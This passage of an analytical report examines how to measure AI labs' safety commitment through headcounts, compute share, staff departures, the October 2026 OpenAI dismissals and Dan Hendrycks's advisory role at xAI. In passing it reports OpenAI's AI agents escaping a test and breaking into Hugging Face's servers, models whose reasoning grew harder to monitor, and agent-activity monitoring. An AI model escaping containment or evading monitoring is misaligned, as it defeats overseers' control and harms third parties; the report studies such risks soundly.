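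| Goldman, August 2024 | Staff focused on AGI safety | About 16 |
| McAleese, 2025 | Technical safety researchers | 15 |
| McAleese, 2025 | Technical safety researchers and governance staff | 25 |
| Kolter, May 2026 | All safety teams, including guardrails, model policy and investigations | About 200 |

On a graph, these numbers would show OpenAI's safety staff falling by half and then growing at least eightfold in under two years. The fall is real if the former researcher's estimates are right, because both use the same definition of safety staff. But most of the apparent recovery probably comes from switching to a broader definition. Counts can show a change in a lab's priorities only if they all include the same kinds of jobs.

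### Safety work outside safety teams

In February 2026, after reports that xAI no longer had a safety team, Elon Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety". He dismissed safety departments as powerless and said they existed to reassure outsiders. He also claimed that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams but made the safest car and the safest rocket. The blogger thezvi quotes the reply in full in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*.

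Part of this argument is correct. People who build a feature often know best how it can go wrong, and they can fix a problem before a separate team would hear about it. If 400 engineers each spend 10% of their time on safety, their work equals 40 FTEs, more than the 30 dedicated people in the invented lab's narrow count. A headcount based on job titles would miss all 40. A lab could also raise this count by moving those engineers' safety tasks to a new department, without increasing the total amount of work.

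thezvi agrees that everyone should share responsibility for safety but argues that a company still needs people dedicated to it, as it does for security, quality control and legal compliance. The post also says Musk's examples are wrong, since Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team and SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. Even if the examples were right, cars and rockets would be an imperfect comparison. A rocket engineer whose part fails usually finds out quickly, while an AI engineer may never learn that a chatbot helped someone plan an attack.

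Dedicated staff also give other people someone to contact. Safety teams at X, Musk's social network, struggled to work out which xAI team to approach with their concerns, according to two people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues. If everyone is responsible for safety but nobody in particular handles complaints, a warning can easily go unanswered.

The claim that safety is everyone's job costs nothing to make, so a lab with no safety staff can make it as easily as one where engineers take safety seriously. A lab that wanted outsiders to believe it could release some of the following:

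- a breakdown of how much time product engineers spend on safety, based on work records instead of their own recollections
- the name of the person responsible for safety at each launch
- examples of features that product teams delayed or dropped because of a risk they had found themselves
- promotion rules under which an engineer loses out by shipping something unsafe

Good results on independent safety tests would also support the case for embedded safety work, particularly if the lab did as well as competitors with large safety teams. The available evidence about xAI mostly points the other way. thezvi quotes a report in which an anonymous former employee said that engineers there immediately pushed changes to the live product and that for a long time no human reviewed them. This is one person's account, and people who leave a company may be unusually critical of it. But it contradicts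 what would have to be true for embedded safety work to replace a team.

Most labs combine dedicated safety teams with safety work spread across the company, and a reorganization can make the two harder to tell apart. The Next Web reported that OpenAI has put its safety and research teams under a single VP of Research and Safety. If researchers now move freely between the two kinds of work, OpenAI could describe all of them as safety staff, and a skeptic could say that the company no longer has a separate safety team, even if the same people are doing the same work as before.

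### AI agents as research labor

Using headcount to measure work means assuming that people do it, which is less and less true at frontier labs. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

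Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the estimate as one of three ways to track AI development. The company took about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each one was. The exact figure may be inaccurate because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. Rating error is less likely to explain the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, if the method stayed the same.

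The estimate covers research and development as a whole, so the share for safety research could be higher or lower. But software already does most of the checking in at least one area of safety, the monitoring of AI agents. Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 records of AI agents' activity every week and sends roughly the 50 most serious to people, according to IT之家. At five minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take about 8,300 hours a week, or more than 200 full-time employees, which is about as many people as OpenAI has working on safety by Kolter's count. Reading the 50 takes about four hours. Two labs with equally small monitoring teams could therefore be checking very different amounts of activity, though the software hasn't replaced 200 jobs, since no lab would have hired that many people to do this by hand.

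AI can also change how a lab divides its effort without changing the safety share of its staff. Suppose 30 of a lab's 1,000 employees work on safety, and AI agents make them 1.5 times as productive while making the other 970 three times as productive. The safety staff then do the work of 45 people, and everyone else does the work of 2,910. Safety is still 3% of the staff but only about 1.5% of the work. This could happen if agents are better at tasks with a clear score, such as making a program run faster, than at deciding whether a model is trustworthy. Safety's share of the work could instead rise if a lab gave its safety researchers more agents than anyone else.

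Measuring computing power would capture the agents' work, since they can't run without it. Anthropic also looked at how it divided its computing power between AI development and safety research during one week in July 2026. But it noted that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so a small share of computing power doesn't imply an equally small share of effort. A fairer comparison would leave out the large training runs and compare the computing power research agents use for safety work with what they use for everything else.

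## Safety teams' resources, authority and departures

Two labs with 30 safety researchers each can give them very different amounts of influence. A headcount leaves out how much computing power the researchers get, which models they can study, whether executives listen to them before a release, and how long they stay.

Safety teams need computing power because most experiments on language models involve training or running one. They also need access to new models, which can have problems that older ones lack. For example, Tomek Korbak investigated why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter he wrote with Wang and Balesni. That work would have been very difficult for someone who could use only the released product.

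Outsiders rarely learn whether anyone at a lab can slow down a release. In one case that became public, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months later, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's safety headcount would have been the same if the executives had acted on the warning, so headcount doesn't measure this kind of influence.

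OpenAI's record is the best documented, so most of the evidence here concerns that company. This probably makes it look worse relative to its rivals than it is. OpenAI made a specific numerical promise in public, so it can be accused of breaking that promise in a way that labs without one can't. Its former staff also give interviews and write essays. A lab whose employees leave quietly looks less troubled, whether they are content or have signed a non-disparagement agreement.

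### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and hoped to solve the problem within four years (Fortune, 2024).

The team never received the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Quartz recounted that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down requests for chips and that the team's budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's short summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

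The pledge covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and the company kept adding more, so OpenAI could have kept the pledge while the team's share of the total fell. If the total tripled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the promised amount would be 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three.

Growth is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow 10- to 20-fold during the team's roughly ten months for the promised amount to shrink to 1–2% of the total. OpenAI also refused requests from the team when it was far below its quota, and closed it after less than a quarter of the four-year pledge period. That doesn't fit well with another argument OpenAI could make, that it had meant to deliver most of the computing power later.

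In CSET's terms, the pledge was an attempt at tying hands, since breaking it would damage OpenAI's reputation. But outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge. The damage came only when insiders talked to a reporter, and by then the team no longer existed.

Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same week. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities and had reached a "breaking point", as quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Sutskever, by contrast, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI and suggested that he was leaving for a project that was personally important to him, according to Fortune (2024). That project turned out to be Safe Superintelligence, so his explanation may have been diplomatic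 and incomplete.

OpenAI then announced a Safety and Security Committee to be led by its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). Some former team members moved to other groups where they could work on similar projects.

### Departures in 2024

Leike and Sutskever were among many who left OpenAI. The estimate that its AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there until April 2024. Goldman names eight others who had left, including John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products, but he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons. He left before many of the others, so he presumably relied on friends there for information about the later months.

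An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about AI risks was crucial, but didn't address the numbers.

Some departures that year were involuntary. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had been on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on the safety team, so the firings count as one or two safety departures depending on the date of the staff list.

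The company was also losing people outside its safety teams. In September, chief technology officer Mira Murati, the chief research officer and a vice president of research announced they were leaving. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman called the changes amicable and uncoordinated.

Safety teams can lose people to reassignment as well as to departures. In 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, to a role in AI reasoning, with safety as a related part of the job, according to *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025). A count of dedicated safety staff would no longer include him.

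### Departures and reorganizations in 2026

In February 2026, several people left safety roles at two labs within about a week. Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that his letter warned that "the world is in peril" but gave no specific reason for leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. HeraldNet reported that he planned to move to England and study poetry.

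Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI that week over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared could lead to users being manipulated. News also came out that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed releasing AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, and she called this "absolutely false", according to KFGO.

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in the same month. Future Humanism (2026), a blog, listed the team alongside that week's resignations, but disbanding a team doesn't reduce the safety headcount if all its members move to other safety jobs in the company. The team had six or seven people, about 3% of the 200 whom Zico Kolter later described as working on safety at OpenAI.

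In July, OpenAI's head of safety was also reportedly about to leave, as part of the reorganization that put safety and research under one executive (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*).

Anthropic had another public resignation in September, that of Jacob Coxon, who probably would not have been counted as safety staff. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but felt they had to win the race.

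Two of Anthropic's safety leads publicly agreed with parts of this and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that senior employees were more worried than junior ones. High retention therefore doesn't show that safety staff are satisfied with how their lab handles the risks. They may stay because they think a less careful person would replace them.

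### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and that each decision followed "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It did not publish the details.

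The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was examining the break-in from outside. He said he heard, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.
- Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.
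- Wang said the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked.

OpenAI disputed that it fired the three employees only over their contact with METR, an outside evaluator. It said they had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond that work, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter, which included keeping models monitorable and giving outside evaluators access.

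Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. It would help to know how OpenAI had treated product staff who broke the same rules. If it only warned them, its explanation for firing the safety researchers would look much weaker. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR or limit evaluators' access. Altman had promised on September 12 to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and outsiders can check whether he keeps that promise. Keeping it wouldn't prove that the dismissals were fair, but it would be evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted to get rid of outside scrutiny.

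On October 3, David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He praised his former colleagues but thought the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup stop one mistake from causing a disaster.

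According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving its live monitoring of models and working more with outside testers. Constantin also reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. So the tests had some effect on what OpenAI released, at least while the company was under intense scrutiny.

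Someone counting OpenAI's outputs would have found 12 safety reports and might have taken them as a sign of care, but the person who led the reports thought OpenAI was not careful enough. A headcount would also have missed most of what happened, because Robinson and the three dismissed researchers made up about 2% of Kolter's 200, and OpenAI could have replaced all four within a few months.

### Explaining a departure

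People usually explain departures and reorganizations in one of three ways. The staff may have lost influence, they may have left for ordinary reasons in a market full of job offers, or the lab may have moved safety work into its main research teams.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a June 2024 newsletter piece, describes safety teams' loss of influence as a familiar pattern at technology companies. In its account, executives support a safety team at first, then lose interest and gradually cut its funding. Some employees speak out, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganization and calls its work everyone's responsibility. The piece gives earlier examples from Meta and Google.

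The explanations predict somewhat different evidence.

| Evidence | Lost influence | Ordinary turnover | Work moved into research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Refused resources, ignored objections | Pay, a startup, study, exhaustion | Similar work on another team |
| Next job | Often safety work elsewhere | All kinds | Same lab |
| Replacement | None, or someone with less power | Someone of similar rank, fairly soon | A leader responsible for both areas |
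| Retention of safety staff | Worse than for other researchers | About the same | About the same or better |

Leike's departure best fits the explanation of lost influence. He complained about OpenAI's priorities, others told reporters that his team couldn't get chips, OpenAI closed the team, and he took a nearly identical job at Anthropic. Sharma's departure is harder to classify. The poetry degree suggests he wanted to do something else, but his remark about values suggests some disappointment with Anthropic, or perhaps with people in general.

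The reasons employees give for leaving are useful but biased. They may keep quiet to protect friendships, shares or future jobs, and some may exaggerate because a dramatic letter gets more attention. Companies' lawyers advise them to say as little as possible about individuals. Claims that someone could check, such as that a request for chips was refused, deserve more weight than general statements about culture.

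OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, at $555,000 a year plus equity. The salary suggests that the company took the job seriously, but it doesn't show whether the new head could delay a launch. The post had changed hands more than once since 2023, which makes it harder for anyone in it to build influence.

The July reorganization looks like the clearest example of safety work moving into research. The change could help if the new executive gives safety researchers earlier access to models and more computing power. It could also leave one person responsible for both safety and speed, with no senior colleague to argue for safety alone when the two conflict. To judge the effect, outsiders would need to compare how often safety staff got what they asked for before and after July, because comparing headcounts would be almost useless for this.

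### Retention

Retention is the share of people employed at the start of a period who are still there at the end. If the 16 staff in Kokotajlo's later figure were all among the original 30, retention was 53%. If three of them had joined in the meantime, retention was 13 out of 30, or 43%, even though the headcount was still 16.

AI companies constantly hire each other's staff, so a low figure means little without a comparison. There doesn't seem to be a public figure for OpenAI's overall turnover in those months, but we can estimate how high it would have to be for the safety departures to look ordinary. If each employee had a 15% chance of leaving, we would expect four or five of the 30 to go, and the chance of losing 14 or more would be less than 1 in 20,000. At 30%, we would expect nine departures, and the chance of at least 14 would be about 4%.

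The calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to leave, but a researcher is more likely to leave when a manager leaves or a team closes. Large clusters of departures are therefore more common than they would be if the decisions were independent. Still, if Kokotajlo's figures are roughly right, ordinary turnover alone is a poor explanation for losing nearly half the group in a few months. Something probably affected this group in particular, possibly a loss of influence or a rival hiring several friends. Fortune noted that Schulman also joined Anthropic.

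A safety team's retention is best compared with that of other researchers at the same lab, because salespeople and lawyers have a different job market. Small teams still give noisy results, since one resignation from a team of six lowers its retention to 83%. Comparing labs over several years would be more informative, and a lab could publish the figures without naming anyone.

### Compute share as an alternative

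Compute share, the fraction of a lab's computing power that goes to safety, can be a stronger signal of commitment than headcount because it usually costs more. For example, a hypothetical lab might spend $10 billion a year on computing power and employ 200 safety staff at $1 million each. The staff would cost $200 million, while giving them 20% of the computing power would cost $2 billion, and even 5% would cost $500 million. The lab would also give up other uses of the chips, such as training its next model sooner or serving more customers.

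A lab can take back computing power much more easily than it can lay off 200 people. It can reassign chips within hours, and nobody outside will notice. A pledge of computing power is therefore weak evidence of commitment unless someone regularly checks that the lab is keeping it.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a lab's total computing power from its spending and data centers, but they can't see how much of it goes to safety research. A data center may draw about the same amount of electricity whether researchers use it to train a product or to study how a model deceives people. OpenAI's split between safety and other work became a public issue only because people familiar with the team told reporters about it.

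Publishing a percentage wouldn't be enough, because a lab could get very different figures by choosing what to divide by. For example, if safety research used two of a lab's 100 units of computing power, its share would be 2% of the total but higher as a percentage of the computing power used for research alone.

| What the lab divides by | Units | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including serving customers | 100 | 2% |
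| Research and training | 40 | 5% |
| Research without the large training runs | 10 | 20% |

All three percentages are accurate, but only the last would look like a 20% commitment. A lab would also have to say which work it counts as safety. If it included all training on human feedback, much of the computing power used to make a chatbot pleasant to use would count. It would need to convert different kinds of chips into a common unit and report averages over months, since a single week could fall just before or after a large experiment. It should separately report any computing power that it set aside but the safety team never used.

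An outside evaluator could check the figures against the lab's scheduling records. Rounding the published share to the nearest ten percentage points would turn both 1% and 4% into zero, so narrower bands would work better for small shares.

Compute share also has weaknesses as a measure. A lab could inflate it by running wasteful experiments, and a low share isn't necessarily a problem, because a team that needs only 2% of the lab's compute and gets it has enough.

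If safety researchers are 12% of a lab's researchers and use 5% of its computing power for research, each uses on average about 42% as much as the average researcher (5 / 12). The lab could be neglecting them, or their experiments could need less computing power. A record of refused requests would help distinguish the two. If safety staff asked for 10% and got 5%, while other teams got nearly everything they asked for, the lab was putting other work first.

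## Dan Hendrycks at xAI and advisers without authority

When xAI launched in July 2023, its website listed one adviser, Dan Hendrycks. He had founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, after finishing a computer science PhD at Berkeley. Two months before the launch, CAIS had published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. VentureBeat called the appointment the clearest sign yet that these labs and xAI were bringing such concerns to the mainstream. But Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, had told VentureBeat that talk of extinction was a distraction from the real problems and benefits of current AI.

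Before Hendrycks joined xAI, the CAIS newsletter, which he edits, warned in 2023 that a new AI company under Elon Musk would probably increase competition between developers and leave less time for safety. He then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company planned to approach safety, and his recruitment began with that email, according to TIME. Hendrycks later said that the warning still stood, but that he expected Musk's money to make xAI a top-tier company and preferred to advise it. He also said that Musk had agreed in their first meeting that they shouldn't try to win an "extinction race".

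xAI paid Hendrycks $1 a year and gave him no equity, which he said was to avoid conflicts of interest, and he went on running CAIS. In November 2024 he took a similar role at Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models. That job also came without equity and paid $12 a year, or 12 times his xAI salary, as he pointed out to Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*.

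By late November 2026, Hendrycks had probably stopped advising xAI. *Dan Hendrycks* (SCAI, 2025), a contributor page from a Singapore AI conference, still listed his xAI role in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) described him as an xAI adviser that July. On November 18, 2026, he joined a panel at The New York Times' DealBook Summit. According to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), the host said that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. The host doesn't seem to have named them, but xAI was the best known of the companies he had advised, so it was presumably among them unless he had already left. On the panel, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, which would have applied to xAI's too.

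### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Most of what outsiders know about Hendrycks's work inside xAI comes from a lawsuit. Devin Kim, an engineer there from April 2024 to September 2025, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in June 2026, alleging that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. The following account comes from the *Complaint* (2026) by Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, so all of it is one side's allegations.

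Before accepting the job, Kim asked to speak with Hendrycks and an xAI cofounder about the company's approach to safety. Those conversations were important to his decision to join. He later built the platform that thousands of xAI workers used to collect training data, and he recruited the company's head of information security.

From December 2024 Kim reported to another cofounder, Jimmy Ba. That month he complained to Ba and Hendrycks that safety had too few resources. In January 2025 he told them that Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons. He later proposed stronger tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. Ba responded to such concerns, including some that Hendrycks raised, by saying that "AI safety is useless". On another occasion Ba said that AI would kill everyone anyway and that he just wanted to build superintelligence as fast as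 possible.

In June 2025, Kim and Hendrycks began a project on Grok's political bias and its treatment of different racial groups. Kim first got the backing of Keiran Paster, who led a research team, because he thought he needed it for such a sensitive subject; Hendrycks's support was apparently not enough. After Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts in July, Kim moved to the safety team full-time. He sent a report on discrimination to the legal department in August and later presented his findings to Musk.

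Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their results in the week of September 15. That Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room and told him the project was "not working out". Kim phoned Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for firing him. Ba had Kim end the call, told him he was fired and left. Hendrycks argued with Ba again that night and told Kim that Ba kept changing his reason for the firing. Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back and got no answer.

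xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to questions about the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. When Kim testified to the New York City Council in October, a SpaceX government relations manager at the same hearing said she did not know about his firing, as Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reported. The companies don't seem to have publicly answered the specific allegations. The nearest thing to xAI's explanation is Ba's remark that the project wasn't working out, and that comes from Kim.

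Kim's account should be treated with some caution because he is asking for damages and filed the lawsuit three days before SpaceX's planned stock market debut, when bad publicity could have been especially harmful. CAIS had named Kim its president the week before, so Hendrycks isn't an independent witness for him. But xAI should be able to disprove some of the allegations if they are false, because the report to the legal department, the phone call and the message to Musk should all have left records. The allegations about Ba's opinions are harder to check.

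The complaint portrays Musk as expecting proper safety testing and Ba as ignoring his instructions. It also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that European law required, until Musk intervened. If that is accurate, the person at xAI who could overrule Ba on safety was Musk, not the safety adviser.

### xAI's safety staff

Kim's firing may have removed a third of the team at xAI, where only two or three people worked on preventing major harms. It would have barely changed a safety headcount at OpenAI. Kim's lawyers list Hendrycks with the "other members of the AI safety team". Counting him as staff would have increased a two-person team to three, although he was unpaid and had another job.

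The company had about 30 employees when Kim arrived, and according to the complaint it grew to thousands of workers, many of whom collected training data. A safety team that went from two people out of 30 to three out of 3,000 would fall from 7% of the workforce to 0.1%.

Kim also alleges that most of the safety team left after he did, though on a team this small that could mean two people. Norman Mu, who had led safety work on Grok's training, left in early 2026, around the time of the reports that xAI no longer had a safety team. The company was advertising for safety staff then, so it may have been replacing some of those who left.

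Ba left in February too. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that he had led both research and safety at xAI, so the person in charge of safety was also responsible for making Grok more capable. By then half of the founding team had gone, and at least six other researchers had left within a few weeks. With so many people leaving, the safety departures alone are weak evidence that xAI treated its safety staff worse than everyone else. Kim's allegations are more informative because they include specific requests and Ba's replies.

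### Six tests of an adviser's authority

A company can give the title of safety adviser to someone who reviews every launch or to someone who gets a phone call twice a year. The following questions help to tell them apart:

1. Access to information: can the adviser see test results and launch plans without relying on someone's goodwill?
2. Consultation before release: does the lab have to ask for the adviser's view before it launches a model?
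3. Stop authority: can the adviser delay or block the launch?
4. Protection from removal: can the people whose plans the adviser criticizes end the appointment?
5. Freedom to speak: can the adviser publicly criticize the lab, including after leaving?
6. Time committed: does the adviser have enough hours to understand what the lab is doing?

Hendrycks had some access to information through Kim, who worked with him on tests of Grok and told him about problems. He also knew enough about xAI's testing to defend it in public. But on Kim's account, much of what Hendrycks learned came from an employee who chose to tell him, and xAI cut that employee off from its systems within hours. Whether Hendrycks had a right to see anything himself isn't public.

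An adviser's access also determines how much outsiders can learn from the adviser's silence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a lab rushed a launch. If the adviser learns of every rushed launch and publicly objects to 60% of them, hearing no objection lowers the chance to about 15%. If the adviser learns of only a quarter of rushed launches and objects to 60% of those, hearing no objection lowers it only to about 27%. People who find a lab's adviser reassuring are probably assuming that the adviser would know about a rushed launch.

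It isn't known whether xAI had to consult Hendrycks before releasing a model. Kim alleges that Ba resisted adding safeguards to Grok 4 despite advice from Kim "and others", who may have included Hendrycks. If they did, Hendrycks gave advice before at least one launch, but that wouldn't show that anyone was required to ask for it.

There is no public evidence that Hendrycks had the authority to stop a release. If Kim's account of his own firing is right, Hendrycks couldn't protect the job of someone working with him on a safety project, so he probably couldn't have held back a new version of Grok, which mattered far more to xAI's business.

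The terms of Hendrycks's appointment don't seem to be public either, so it is unknown how well he is protected from removal. Advisers usually have little protection, because a company can stop inviting them to meetings without formally dismissing them.

Hendrycks seems to have been fairly free to speak about AI policy. While advising xAI, he played a big part in drafting SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI, which the governor vetoed. CAIS made Kim its president in June 2026. If Hendrycks was still advising xAI then, he was doing so while his nonprofit's president was suing the company, which few employees could do. But he doesn't seem to have publicly criticized xAI over the firing when it happened. Loyalty, a confidentiality agreement or the hope of changing more from inside could each explain this.

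It is unknown how much time Hendrycks spent on xAI. He was also running CAIS, which already had more than a dozen employees in 2023, and advising Scale AI. If he worked half a day a week for xAI, he would have been a tenth of a full-time employee. His hours can't be estimated from his salary of $1 a year, which would be the same however much he worked.

### Traces of influence

An adviser with no formal power can still change what a lab does. The clearest sign of this at xAI is its risk management framework, which describes how the company tests for severe risks. The August 2025 version uses several benchmarks that CAIS helped to create, including WMDP (weapons knowledge), MASK (honesty), and a test of practical virology.

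MASK was a good choice by the standard that Hendrycks and his coauthors set in their work on safetywashing. But xAI required only that its models lie in fewer than half of the test cases. The company also used MASK as its main measure of the risk of losing control of a model. That is a lot to infer from a test of lying, since a model could be honest and still do dangerous things that nobody asked it about.

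A lab gives up almost nothing by choosing a benchmark, while a strict limit can delay a launch. So the framework is decent evidence that Hendrycks influenced how xAI measured risk, but not that he influenced how much risk it would accept. He may have asked for a stricter limit and lost the argument. Even the choice of benchmarks isn't conclusive, because the benchmarks are public and any lab can use them.

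xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and critics inferred that it had done no serious safety testing. Hendrycks denied that xAI had skipped tests for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not released the results. xAI didn't answer when Fortune asked whether a system card existed. It published one in August, about six weeks after the launch.

Hendrycks's statement was useful because someone who knew the company was risking his reputation on a claim that later evidence could contradict. It also helped xAI by giving readers who trusted him a reason to worry less about Grok 4 when they knew only that the model had been tested, which is much less useful than knowing the results.

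Musk publicly supported SB 1047, while OpenAI opposed it. This could be another sign of Hendrycks's influence, but Musk had been calling for AI regulation since 2014 and may not have needed persuading. The bias project is stronger evidence of influence because, according to Kim, its results reached Musk. It isn't clear what xAI did with them, and the company fired one of the two people running the project a few days after Kim briefed Musk on its progress.

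### Working without pay or equity

Refusing equity removes a conflict of interest. If Hendrycks had owned 0.1% of a company worth $200 billion, his stake would have been worth $200 million, and a warning that lowered the company's value could have cost him millions. Equity also gives a company power over people who haven't received all of it yet. Kim alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting (becoming his to keep). Employees who know this can happen have a reason to keep quiet that Hendrycks, without equity, didn't have.

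He could also have resigned from xAI at any time without losing much income. According to VentureBeat, CAIS got more than 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, when he was appointed.

An adviser the lab doesn't pay can still have financial conflicts of interest. During the debate over SB 1047, critics pointed out that Hendrycks had invested in Gray Swan, which makes tools for auditing AI models, and argued that the bill would force companies to use such tools. Goldman reported that Hendrycks said he would sell his stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Working with xAI also gave him nonfinancial benefits. It connected him to Musk, who became close to the incoming Trump administration in late 2024, and gave CAIS a major lab that used its benchmarks. Someone trying to influence AI policy might be more reluctant to lose those benefits than a salary.

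Being unpaid doesn't give an adviser leverage. An adviser without stop authority can mainly threaten to resign and explain why, which works only when giving in would cost the lab less than the resignation. Suppose a public resignation would cost a lab $5 million in bad press and lost recruits. The lab would agree to an extra round of testing that costs $1 million, but it wouldn't delay a launch by a month if the delay cost $50 million. The adviser can therefore win many small improvements but still lose every argument over expensive decisions, which are the ones that would show whether the lab is committed to safety.

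If Hendrycks remained xAI's adviser until November 2026, he stayed for 14 months after Kim's firing. He may have thought, perhaps rightly, that he could still do some good there. But when an adviser stays after losing a serious dispute, the lab will probably take the next threat to resign less seriously. If the adviser then leaves without saying what went wrong, outsiders learn almost nothing from the departure.

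The lab benefits from the adviser's reputation. Kim's decision to join xAI is the best example, if his account is accurate. He joined partly because he thought xAI took safety seriously, and a conversation with Hendrycks, whom xAI paid $1 a year, helped recruit him. Kim's tools became central to training Grok, and most of the work he describes made the company better at building AI. This doesn't require dishonesty from Hendrycks, who may have told Kim exactly what he believed in early 2024.

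Hendrycks argued for joining xAI on the grounds that it would be powerful with or without him. That is hard to dismiss, since Musk could afford to build a frontier lab. If Hendrycks's advice prevented even one serious accident, that would outweigh any harm from making xAI look respectable, and outsiders would never hear about the accident he prevented. But the same argument would justify advising almost any well-funded lab, however reckless, so it gives outsiders no reason to think better of xAI, even if it can explain why a good adviser would take the job.

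### Two bodies at OpenAI

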